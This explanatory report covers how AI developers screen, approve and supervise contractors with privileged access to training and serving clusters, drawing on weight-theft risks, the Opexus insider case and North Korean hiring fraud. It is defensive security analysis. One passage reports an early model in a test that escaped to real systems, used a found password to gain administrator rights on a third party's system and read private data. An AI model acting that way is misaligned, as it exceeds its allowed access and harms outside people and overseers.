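# Supervising contractors with privileged access to AI training and serving infrastructure

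## Who works on AI infrastructure from outside, and what their access allows

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, train and run on clusters of thousands of specialised computers. An *AI developer*, the company that trains and owns such a model, seldom maintains all those computers itself. It rents many of them from a *hosting provider*, which owns or runs the data centre or cloud. Chip makers, storage vendors, building firms and staffing agencies also send workers. A *contractor* here is anyone who works on an AI developer's systems without being its employee, including the staff of hosts, vendors and agencies.

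Many contractors need *privileged access*, meaning rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as changing system settings, running code as an administrator or reading any file. Companies supervise them by screening them before the work starts, approving particular tasks, keeping and reviewing records, building technical limits into the machines, and assigning an *escort* (an authorised person who accompanies an unauthorised one and watches or carries out the work). Little is publicly known about how AI developers do this. The best-documented arrangement, Microsoft's "digital escorts", comes from US government clouds, so its implications for AI developers rest partly on analogy.

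Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies heavily on outside companies for computing capacity. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which reviews the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300. The post also quotes the Wall Street Journal's tally of Anthropic's cloud commitments: $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, reports a further agreement worth up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, itself an AI developer. Each of these companies has its own engineers, suppliers and subcontractors.

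The most valuable thing on the machines is the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. RAND, a US research organisation, explained why they matter more than any other component in a 2024 study of how to protect them. Producing weights takes computing power, data and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids that work and expense. To run the model without restrictions or monitoring, the thief needs only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and some computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

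### The layers of a cluster

The lowest layer of the infrastructure is the building, its power and cooling, and the racks that hold the machines. Electricians, cooling engineers, guards and the host's technicians work there, along with vendors' field engineers who swap failed parts. A developer that rents space at many sites relies on these workers because it cannot staff every site itself and some part of a large cluster is always failing. A technician at a rack can cut the power, damage a cable or carry off a drive without a password. Whether a stolen drive exposes model weights or users' conversations depends on encryption and where the operator keeps the keys. Tampering with training from the rack is harder because it would require a doctored part or a device plugged into a port.

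The layer above the bare hardware is *firmware*, the low-level code that starts and controls each component. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart, reinstall or monitor the server remotely, even while the main machine is off. Server makers and chip vendors write the firmware and are often the only ones with its source code, so their engineers have to diagnose its faults, while the host's staff install the updates. Someone who controls firmware operates beneath the operating system, where most security software cannot detect them. They could disable many machines at once, or plant code that remains after everything is reinstalled and then reads or alters whatever the server handles.

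Servers, or *hosts*, run an operating system and often a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. In a rented cloud, the provider's engineers patch and repair this layer, and the developer may have no rights over it. An administrator of this layer can normally read any file and inspect the memory of any running program. While the model is running, the administrator can therefore get users' prompts and the model's weights, even if the stored copy of the weights is encrypted. The administrator can also replace the training code or wipe the disks. Some newer hardware reduces this power by shielding a program's memory from the machine's operator.

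A cluster's *control plane* is the software that creates, configures and schedules machines, so it governs everything that runs on them. The host's engineers run it in a public cloud, but software vendors and consultants often help install and repair it in clusters that developers manage themselves. Few people understand such systems well, and a stalled scheduler can leave the whole cluster idle. Without breaking into any particular server, a person with privileged access to the control plane can attach a storage volume full of weights to a machine they control, change the software image from which every server starts, redirect users' traffic to a server that records it, or delete everything. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares common security standards with the design of training clusters. It groups the control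 plane with management controllers and firmware management as one "management plane". A compromise there can cascade across the cluster, and the think tank recommends guarding it at the highest tier.

Accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic, are mostly graphics processors from Nvidia or Google's own designs, and a very fast internal network connects them. Vendors' engineers work on drivers, network switches and the libraries through which the chips exchange data. Only a handful of companies make this equipment, so developers depend on them and have little leverage to demand better security. An engineer who debugs a live training job may see pieces of the weights in the chips' memory, or send a memory dump containing them back to the vendor for analysis. During serving, the same memory holds users' text. A changed driver could also make a training run crash, slow down or compute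 slightly wrong results. Ordinary monitoring is weak here. The Foundation for American Innovation found that these networks lack the inspection points that security standards rely on, and that some techniques from office computing may be infeasible at such data rates.

Long training runs save their state at intervals as *checkpoints*, so that engineers can resume after a crash without losing weeks of work. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Checkpoints are held on specialised storage systems, which the vendor's support staff or the host's storage engineers usually know better than the developer does. A person with administrator rights on such a system could copy a checkpoint, alter it so that training resumes from a corrupted state, or delete it, which would waste all the computing time since the last surviving copy. Users' data are at risk only if they share the same storage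 or were included in the training set.

The top layer is the serving software, which receives a user's request, passes it through the model and returns the answer. Agency programmers may help write it, testing firms probe it before a release, and a cloud company that sells the model to its own customers runs part of it. Developers use outsiders here for specialist skills and to keep up with demand. An outsider can reach the model's weights if their access extends to the machines that load them. Without that access, they could still read prompts and answers, switch off a filter, send users a different version of the model, take the service down or use an unreleased model.

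The think tank based its account on the simplest case, a data centre with one owner and one tenant that only trains models. Renting adds the host's workforce and perhaps other customers on the same systems, and serving models adds users' data.

### Theft and sabotage

Theft sends a copy of the data out and leaves the original in place and working, so a developer that misses the transfer may never learn of it. Catching theft therefore depends on monitoring or restricting how data is read and sent, including who opens the checkpoint files, how much data leaves the network and where it goes. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND judged that this bulk makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Smaller secrets lack this protection, because a password or a user's conversation fits in a short message and an engineer can memorise a model's architecture.

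A cap on outgoing data does not prevent sabotage, because a saboteur can alter a system without taking anything out of it. The useful checks are a second person who reviews each code change, a comparison of files with a known good version, tests of the finished model, and clean copies that the developer can restore. Crude sabotage, such as wiping a storage system, shows up within minutes, but subtle sabotage can go unnoticed for longer. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, treat employees and contractors with privileged access as one group of possible insiders, who could corrupt, for example, training data, training code, or the AI systems that grade a new model. They expect the damage to be hard to detect, and it could compound from one generation to the next because developers use existing models to build new ones.

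A developer that finds sabotage in time can go back to a sound checkpoint and pay for the lost computing time, but it cannot undo the theft of model weights. As Delaney and colleagues point out, a thief can retrain the copy to remove its safety measures and use it without any of the developer's safeguards. Many of those safeguards are built into the weights themselves, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, so the thief can change them.

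A supervisor who grants read-only access to a checkpoint prevents tampering but not copying. A contractor who may replace a program file but not read any weights can tamper with the system but can't copy the weights. Full administrator rights allow both, and also let the contractor switch off some of the checks. This makes repairs awkward, because they so often seem to need administrator rights.

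### How contractors differ from employees

Contractors answer first to another employer, which sets their tasks, pay and discipline, whereas employees who break a rule answer directly to the developer. The developer can ask for a contractor's removal from the job but usually cannot dismiss them or see their personnel file. The contractor's employer may also be a rival. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that the large cloud providers it relies on sell AI models of their own. Anthropic's concern was prices and access to computing capacity, but those providers' engineers also maintain its machines. A dissatisfied developer cannot easily leave, because most of the cloud contracts in the Wall Street Journal's tally are noncancelable.

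A host may subcontract work to a facilities firm, which hires an agency, which sends a technician. The developer has a contract only with the host and may not know the technician's name. The developer's security rules apply to the technician only if every company in between has written them into the next contract and enforces them.

Short stays give colleagues little chance to get to know a contractor, which removes a safeguard that offices hardly think about. A team that has worked with someone for a year can tell that person's odd requests from normal ones, but nobody can do that for a specialist who comes in for a three-hour repair.

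Much of the work is also remote. Vendors pass faults between support centres around the clock, so an engineer in one country may start a session that an engineer in another finishes. The supervisor can see the commands but has to trust the vendor about who is typing them.

The last difference is who grants the access and how far it reaches. A developer's employee has an account on the developer's systems, and the developer can restrict or close it. A cloud engineer's access comes from the host and often covers a whole fleet of machines that serves many customers. When such an engineer logs in to fix a fault, the developer may have no part in the decision and no record of the login in its own systems.

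None of this makes a contractor more likely than an employee to intend harm. Employees tend to know better where the valuable things are. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company's listed risks include people who might take a job under a false identity and employees who might come under outside pressure. Contractors and employees differ in how much the developer can see and decide.

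### A failing storage node

Suppose a developer is training a model on a rented cluster. Every hour the run saves a checkpoint across a group of storage machines, or nodes. One night a node begins to lose data. If it fails completely, the next checkpoint will not finish, and any crash after that will erase hours of work on thousands of accelerators.

A storage engineer employed by the hosting provider connects from another city and asks for administrator rights on the node. The engineer proposes to read the system's logs, run the storage vendor's diagnostic program, copy the data from the failing disks to a healthy node, and then update the disk controller's firmware and restart. The supervisor on duty works for the developer and knows the training run well, but has never administered this storage product.

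Logs sometimes contain passwords, but reading them otherwise seems harmless. The diagnostic program is harder to judge because it comes from the vendor as a finished file and runs with full rights, and the supervisor knows what it does only from the engineer's description. The third request is for a bulk copy of a checkpoint, which differs from the start of a theft only in its destination, and the supervisor sees that destination as a machine name or a string of digits. Sabotage through the firmware update would be similarly hard to detect, because a good update and a malicious one both replace low-level code that the supervisor cannot read.

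The supervisor could refuse everything and risk the run, or grant full rights until morning, which would get the node fixed soonest but leave the developer relying on trust alone. There are also narrower options. The supervisor could allow the four steps one at a time, each with rights that expire after an hour. They could watch the session and stop it at the first unexpected command, if they can recognise one. They could type the commands themselves as the engineer dictates, so that the engineer never holds the rights, though a harmful command does the same damage whoever types it. They could wake a colleague who knows storage. Or, if the failing disks allow it and there is time, they could have the developer's own software move the checkpoint elsewhere first, then let the engineer work on an empty node.

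Time pressure affects all of these. The Foundation for American Innovation observed that the cost of idle computers complicates decisions about containment and recovery, and an honest engineer will press for speed just as a dishonest one would. Broken disks returned to the vendor under warranty also carry pieces of the checkpoint out of the building, unless someone has encrypted or destroyed the data.

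In the scene, the developer gets to decide, but that may not be so where the host manages the storage as a service. The host's supervisor may then handle the whole request, in which case the developer hears of it the next day or not at all.

### The public record

The public record contains no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's guarded weights, by a contractor or anyone else. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second International AI Safety Report with guidance from more than 100 experts, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Nothing made public by early December 2026 contradicts this. Alper wrote in a later Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights were known, and she named none. She was reporting on letters in which the US congressman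 Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally. The companies had not responded when the story was published. Alper distinguished such theft from *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distillation, which doesn't require access to the developer's machines.

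By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. The cases were a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online. Mistral, a French developer, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had already shared the weights with outsiders, so neither leak shows how well a developer protects weights it intends to keep private.

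The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because copying leaves the original untouched and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. Developers act as if the danger were real. Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carried the story and noted that Reuters could not verify it. Such a rating measures exposure and does not show that anyone has broken in.

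The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, describes accusations against two insiders, neither of them a contractor. US prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. An intern allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code, though the programme learned of this case from press reports that gave little detail.

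Contractors appear in two incidents from 2026. In April, Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had used Mythos, a model it had restricted to selected organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* says the access ran through a vendor's systems and that Anthropic had found no breach beyond them. A worker at a contractor reportedly used existing access to get in and shared the model with a small group. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew from an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment firm that handles data for AI companies. On this account, the group used the model but did not take its weights, and Anthropic could still cut the group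 off.

In the other incident, which involved no ill will, an outside testing partner left internet access on during security tests of Anthropic's models, despite instructions to turn it off. Four models reached real computer systems from what should have been a sealed environment, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version, found a stored password, gained administrator rights on a third party's system, changed settings there and read a person's private data. Hindustan Times took these details from Anthropic's filing, in which the company said it had found no sign that the models were deliberately trying to escape oversight. Screening the partner's staff for bad intent would not have helped, because the problem was a network setting that someone had to check before the tests began.

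## Screening contractors and ending their access

Before a contractor starts work, someone usually tries to confirm the person's identity and find out whether anything in their past is a reason to deny them access to the machines. The checks build on one another. For example, a search of court records can miss a person's record if the identity check got their name wrong.

### From proof of identity to repeat checks

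US employers must inspect documents that prove a new employee's identity and right to work, and record them on the federal Form I-9. When a subcontractor employs the worker, the subcontractor does this, and the AI developer normally never sees the documents. The rule does not cover self-employed contractors. Kim (2026), in *North Korea's best exploit is your org chart*, writes that many contractors never complete the form and get the job after a video call and a signed agreement.

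The criminal and employment checks come next. The worker's direct employer usually orders them from a commercial screening firm, which searches court records over a fixed number of years and asks former employers to confirm dates and job titles. A developer separated from that employer by a chain of subcontracts may get only a contract clause promising that someone ran a check. The developer may not know how many years or which countries the search covered, and a search of US courts finds nothing about an engineer who has always lived elsewhere.

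Interviewers check whether the person knows what their CV says they know and whether their face matches their identity document. The agency or vendor conducts these interviews because it does the hiring. The developer might add its own call for a programmer who will stay six months, but probably not for a technician the host sends to swap a disk.

A private company can't grant a security clearance. A government agency has to need the person for classified work, and government investigators then examine them in far more detail than a screening firm would. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists the tools the US government uses on people with clearances: common guidelines for deciding who qualifies, continuous vetting afterwards, and monitoring of what users do on classified networks. Training a commercial model requires no clearance, so most people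 in a developer's data centres have no reason to hold one.

Repeat checks cover changes since hiring, such as an arrest or sudden debt. Outside government, whether they happen depends on the contract, because the subcontractor would have to pay for them and has little reason to do so voluntarily.

The law also restricts how a private company can screen workers. A US employer that orders a report from a screening firm needs the worker's written consent, and must show the worker the report before rejecting them because of it. Most private employers may not ask applicants to take a lie-detector test, and they generally may not ask about medical treatment before offering the job. They also generally may not reject someone for their citizenship or national origin unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Most private employers cannot search the FBI's criminal database. If a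 worker has a security clearance, the employer learns that the government granted it but not what the investigators found. In the European Union, a private company may process criminal records only where the law specifically allows it.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Good figures on the accuracy of screening are hard to find, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hosting provider and its suppliers employ 10,000 contractors, and 5 of them are hostile. A screen catches 60% of the hostile workers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 3 hostile workers and about 200 honest ones, so about one flagged worker in 68 is hostile. The other 2 hostile workers pass, along with nearly 9,800 honest ones.

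The screen still helps, because it cuts the share of hostile workers from one in 2,000 to about one in 4,900. A stricter screen that caught 80% of hostile workers and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones would stop one more hostile worker, but it would also put about 800 more honest workers under suspicion.

A flag is therefore a reason to investigate someone, not proof that they are hostile. A company that dismisses everyone it flags will lose about 200 honest workers to remove 3 hostile ones, and a company that investigates them all needs the staff to do it. Passing the screening proves little either, since 2 of the remaining 9,797 workers are hostile. Supervisors cannot tell which 2, so any limits meant for those 2 have to apply to everyone who does the same work.

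If only 200 contractors can reach the model weights, the same screen produces about 4 false alarms, few enough for investigators to spend a week on each. At the same rate of hostility, the chance that the group includes any hostile worker is only about one in ten. This is a reason to cut the number of people with access before spending money on better checks.

Real adversaries are harder to screen out than those in the example. A foreign intelligence service can choose recruits with clean records, which lowers the share that the screen catches, and some people turn hostile only after they are hired.

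### The Opexus twins

Opexus, a software company in Washington, hosts records for more than 45 federal agencies. In 2023 and 2024 it hired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, as engineers. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, among other crimes, and a court had sentenced Muneeb to 39 months in prison and Sohaib to 24. Sohaib had committed some of those offences while working as a contractor at the State Department.

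The company did run background checks, which went back seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. A seven-year search made in 2023 reaches only to 2016, so it just missed the 2015 guilty pleas, although a web search would have found the news reports. Federal law did not require this limit, since it lets screening firms report convictions of any age. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. If those years are counted back from the date of the check to the date of conviction, a check made today would still miss the 2015 convictions.

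Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agency insisted on its own background check, found the convictions that Opexus had missed, and warned the company. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that his security clearances would come through. They never did, and he said Opexus kept moving him from task to task instead.

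Opexus dismissed both brothers in a video meeting on February 18, 2025. It shut off Sohaib's access during the call but left Muneeb's open. Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that Muneeb then issued commands for 56 minutes. He first locked the databases so nobody else could change them, then deleted them. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* puts the total at about 96 databases of government information. Bloomberg reported that Muneeb copied 1,805 files to a USB drive more than an hour after the dismissal. The Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* also alleges that, about a minute after deleting one database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

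Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on April 15, 2026. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that he has since tried to withdraw the plea. On May 7 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, and he faces up to 21 years in prison. The Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026, but doesn't specify which brother it is for.

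The trial also revealed that on February 1, while both brothers still worked at Opexus, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to Muneeb. The password was then used to access that person's email. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated within days of the deletions, had reported no malicious activity by the twins beyond the incident. Opexus told at least some clients that it had no evidence the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, yet Mandiant found the 1,805 copied files.

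Opexus also held a certification under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. In a letter to the company, published by the Senate HELP Committee (2026), Senator Bill Cassidy pointed out that contractors need a personnel screening policy to be certified. Opexus had such a policy and still hired the twins. An AI developer that accepts a host's certificate as evidence of good screening risks the same failure.

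### Closing the accounts

Ending a departing worker's access, or *offboarding*, has to be complete and done in the right order. Somebody first lists everything the person can use, including badges, remote-access programs, shared passwords and digital keys stored in scripts. Administrators then close it all just before the person learns of the dismissal. They must also end any session in progress, because closing an account does not always do so. The team changes its shared passwords. According to an email that Sohaib sent to dozens of federal employees after his dismissal, everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for the databases. If so, closing one person's account would not have been enough.

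The employer also needs to lock the company laptop remotely. Both Akhter brothers' laptops were wiped before Opexus got them back, and wiping a laptop destroys evidence. When two people are as close as these brothers, a plan to dismiss one has to cover both people's accounts from the start.

The company that dismisses a contractor often doesn't control the contractor's accounts. If an agency fires a storage engineer on Friday afternoon and doesn't tell the hosting provider until Monday, the engineer keeps administrator rights over the weekend, and the developer may find out even later. The developer can require notice before a dismissal in its contracts, and it can make every outside account expire on a set date unless a named employee renews it. An expiry date would not have stopped Muneeb Akhter, who needed less than an hour, but it does close accounts that everyone has forgotten.

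Controls will therefore not prevent all damage, and how much of it is permanent depends on backups. Several agencies told people that Opexus had lost any records requests filed over four days in February, and at the Export-Import Bank the outage affected requests for a month. If a dismissed administrator deleted an AI developer's checkpoints, the developer could recover them only from copies that the administrator had no access rights to.

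### Workers hired under other people's names

The Akhters used their own names, but North Korea sends IT workers into remote jobs under false ones, which defeats the identity check and most of the screening that follows. The worker applies under the stolen or rented identity of a real American, so the criminal check covers the American's record and comes back clean. The employer posts a laptop to a US address, where a paid helper keeps it running and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The worker's logins then appear to come from that address. Helpers often keep dozens of these laptops together in what investigators call a *laptop farm*.

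Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas in September 2026 and seized about 187 devices. An indictment made public in October charges 14 people over a scheme that ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and earned about $3 million. The Justice Department counted more than 70 affected US companies. The FBI also warned that the North Korean workers increasingly pay Americans to sit job interviews, appear on camera or vouch for a fake identity. A live video interview does not verify a contractor's identity if the person on screen is not the one who will do the work.

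Government hiring has failed too. In July 2026 an FBI official, Todd Hemmen, disclosed that investigators had found a North Korean working remotely for a US federal agency. IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency* cites experts who think the worker more likely came through a contractor or subcontractor, since the agency's own employees are checked extensively. The FBI has not named the agency or said what the worker could reach. The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026) reports that South Korean police disclosed their first case in October, at a private company.

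In April 2026 the Justice Department announced prison sentences for two New Jersey men who had helped such workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies using at least 80 stolen identities. When prosecutors brought the charges in June 2025, they said that one participant overseas had opened files, including export-controlled technical data, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. This is the closest public case to one involving an AI developer. No frontier AI developer is named in the published cases, but prosecutors seldom name the employers, so this is weak evidence that none has hired such a worker.

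For AI infrastructure, the risk of identity fraud comes mainly from contractors who never come to the building, such as vendors' support engineers and agency programmers, since on-site technicians at least have to appear in person. The simplest remedy is to require remote contractors to visit an office once to show their documents and collect their laptops. A paid stand-in could make that visit for them unless someone compares faces again later.

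Kim lists warning signs that appear after hiring: a laptop sent to an address other than the stated one, a camera that is always broken, a change of bank account soon after the start, and logins at odd hours for the worker's supposed time zone. Each looks innocent by itself, and a different department sees each one. When the worker comes through an agency, the agency knows about the bank account while the developer knows the login times, and neither has an obvious reason to contact the other.

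These workers can still do harm after they are discovered. The FBI reported that some, once fired, threatened to publish company data unless they were paid, and that former managers and their families had received death threats.

Hiring fraud can also target existing employees. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributes the attack to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies responsibility. According to Kim, the attackers posed as an employer and gave a real Binance employee a fake job interview. A background check on that employee would have found nothing wrong.

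### Clearance-style vetting for AI developers

*AI Security Priorities* argues that commercial checks cannot show whether someone is open to blackmail, in touch with a foreign intelligence service or easy to coerce. The agenda proposes adapting the government's clearance system for employees and contractors who handle weights, training data or sensitive code. Investigators would look at a person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, substance use, employment and social media. Clearance would have several levels, each giving access to certain systems. Investigators would repeat the check at intervals or whenever a person's access changed significantly.

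The agenda describes two ways the government could vet AI researchers in sensitive roles. It could extend its clearances to them, or it could run only selected parts of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Either way, companies would need new legal authority, because a private employer may not demand much of what a clearance investigator can. The agenda also recommends that agencies give developers unclassified warnings about how foreign states recruit insiders, and that developers hire security officers who know the clearance system. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked the proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not put it among their ten most important.

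The proposal's two main examples don't support it equally well. The North Korean applicants are a good argument for stronger identity checks. The theft in the Google trade-secrets case, which has since ended in a conviction, came after hiring, so it is a better argument for repeat checks and limits on what one person can copy. Clearances have also failed to stop insiders from taking secrets. Pistillo and colleagues list well-known insiders who had official access to US secrets, including Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, both contractors.

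Cost is the most practical objection to vetting. Somebody has to investigate each person repeatedly, and subcontractors will raise their prices to cover the expense or give up the work. Delay may be a bigger problem than cost, since a full clearance can take months and a failed storage node needs a specialist the same night. If the only specialist has no clearance, the developer must break its rule or wait. *AI Security Priorities* concedes that overly strict vetting can create single points of failure, slow research and put off talented people. Someone with several job offers may well refuse an inquiry into their debts and mental health. These objections are much weaker if the vetting covers only the few hundred people who can reach the weights.

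Discrimination by nationality is a harder problem. Almost all US security clearances go to citizens, but many engineers who build and maintain AI systems are not citizens. A developer that demanded clearances without being legally required to could violate the ban on rejecting workers for their citizenship. Questions about foreign contacts are less restrictive but affect immigrants most, many of whom have relatives abroad and visit them.

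Foreign governments put pressure on people through their families, so the worry has some basis, but screening by nationality is a very imprecise way to address it. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 contractors in the earlier example have close family in a rival state, and all 5 hostile workers are among them. Excluding the whole group would turn away 995 honest people. Such a rule also would not have stopped the Akhters, who grew up in Virginia, or the North Koreans, who applied as Americans.

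## Approving access one task at a time

Supervisors cannot tell which of the people who passed screening are hostile, so they have to limit what everyone can do. The usual principle is *least privilege*, which means giving each person only the rights that the present task needs. Companies drift from it because people gain rights with each new duty and have no reason to give them up. In Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013), Dave Frymier, the security chief of the IT company Unisys, said auditors often find too many administrators. Unisys once found it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems and cut the number to fewer than 15.

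*Just-in-time access* applies the same principle to time. A contractor normally holds no special rights, requests them when a task comes up, and loses them automatically soon afterwards. Suppose an engineer does 100 two-hour jobs a year. If the engineer's rights are permanent, a thief who steals the password can use them in any of the year's 8,760 hours. With just-in-time access, the rights exist for only 200 hours. This protects less against a hostile engineer, who can wait for the next job.

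### From ticket to expiry

A storage engineer who wants to repair a failing node first files a *ticket*, an entry in the fault-tracking system that names the machine, the rights needed, the length of the job and the reason. If the access system links the ticket to an alarm from the monitoring software, the approver can confirm that the node is losing data, but still has only the engineer's word that the repair requires administrator rights. A hostile engineer can also wait for a real fault, or cause one, to justify a request for access.

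The approver can then check whether the account belongs to someone the vendor still employs, whether that person is on duty tonight, whether the node holds checkpoints, and whether anyone else is already working on it. Judging whether narrower rights would be enough requires knowledge of the storage product, and an approver without it tends to check only that the form is complete before approving the request.

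Careful approval becomes harder as the number of requests grows. If 200 contractors each file two requests a day, reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 33 hours of work a day, or four people's full shifts. At 30 seconds each, one person can finish in under three and a half hours, so a company trying to save money will be tempted to rush the reviews. Because nearly all requests are honest, a careless approver can go years without a visible mistake. A company can reduce the workload by letting software approve harmless requests, such as reading a log that contains no secrets, and leaving the rest to a human approver.

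Once the approver agrees, the access system issues a temporary credential, often a digital certificate that specifies the engineer, the machine, the permitted role and the expiry time. The machine checks the certificate's signature and rejects it after it expires. Access can still be broader than the task requires, because many products offer few roles. If the storage software has only "viewer" and "administrator", an engineer who must restart one service also gets the right to copy every file. Approvers also learn to grant four hours for a one-hour job so that they aren't called again during the night.

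The engineer connects to the node through a *gateway*, a guarded machine that checks the credential, opens the session and records it. The network blocks every other route to the node. The gateway can also hold the node's real password so that the engineer never learns it. Some gateways block listed commands or pause a session until a supervisor agrees. They work best on typed commands. When the engineer starts the vendor's diagnostic program, the gateway records that it started but not what it does inside the node.

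At the set time, the system withdraws the engineer's rights. It also has to end the open session and deal with anything the engineer left behind, such as a new account, a copied key or a program scheduled to run later. Otherwise, someone given administrator rights for one hour could create permanent access. The simplest check is to compare the node's accounts and scheduled tasks with a list made before the job. When a repair runs over, the engineer asks for an extension. This is probably the most routine approval, because someone has already agreed to the work and refusing would leave the node half repaired.

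### Requiring two people

One approver may be too few for the most dangerous actions. The US government's main catalogue of security controls, published by the standards institute NIST, includes *dual authorization*, under which the system carries out chosen commands only if two authorised people approve them. NIST leaves the choice of commands to each organisation. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) emphasise operations that involve protected models or the keys that encrypt them. They consider dual authorization particularly important because private companies can't vet people well enough to stop such states from placing or recruiting insiders. For operations on weights, the draft requires at least one of the two people to come from its most heavily vetted tier.

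The draft allows two ways of enforcing the rule. One is an approval workflow, in which software holds the credential needed to act and uses it only after two different accounts have agreed. This is cheap and flexible, and the software can show both approvers the exact command. Its main weakness is that whoever administers the workflow may be able to reduce the required approvals from two to one, add a false approver, or take the credential and bypass the workflow. A developer that uses a workflow therefore has to put changes to it under dual authorization as well.

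The alternative is to split a cryptographic key so that no single person has it. Suppose the key *K* encrypts a stored copy of the weights, and any two of three custodians should be able to open it. The computer picks a random number *a* and gives custodian number *i* the share *K* + *a* × *i*, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. Custodians 1 and 2 can recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second: 2(*K* + *a*) − (*K* + 2*a*) = *K*. Any other pair can recover it with a similar calculation. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is consistent with that custodian's share for exactly one value of *a*. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the general version of this scheme in 1979. It works for any number of custodians, and any number of them can be required to recover the key.

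A split key is harder to bypass than an approval workflow because an administrator can't change the mathematics that requires both shares. But once two custodians combine their shares, the whole key is in a computer's memory, and whoever controls that computer can take it. Companies can reduce this risk by combining the shares inside a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. The custodians also can't control what happens to the weights after decryption. A model that serves users around the clock has to stay decrypted in memory, and two people cannot approve each read.

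Dual authorization suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. On an AI cluster, these would include moving weights out of the protected network, deleting backups, installing firmware across many machines, turning off logging, and granting anyone full rights over the control plane. Routine actions such as reading a fan's temperature should not need two people, because the second approver would soon be agreeing out of habit.

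Emergencies need an exception to the rule requiring a second approval. NIST warns organisations to consider the danger of waiting for that approval when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. A stalled training run seldom endangers anyone, but it wastes money, and the second approver may be asleep. The common solution is a "break-glass" account that one person can open alone. Opening it immediately alerts several others, and someone has to review each use the next day. An insider who can cause an outage can use it as an excuse to open the account. If engineers use the account every week, the company in practice no longer requires a second approval.

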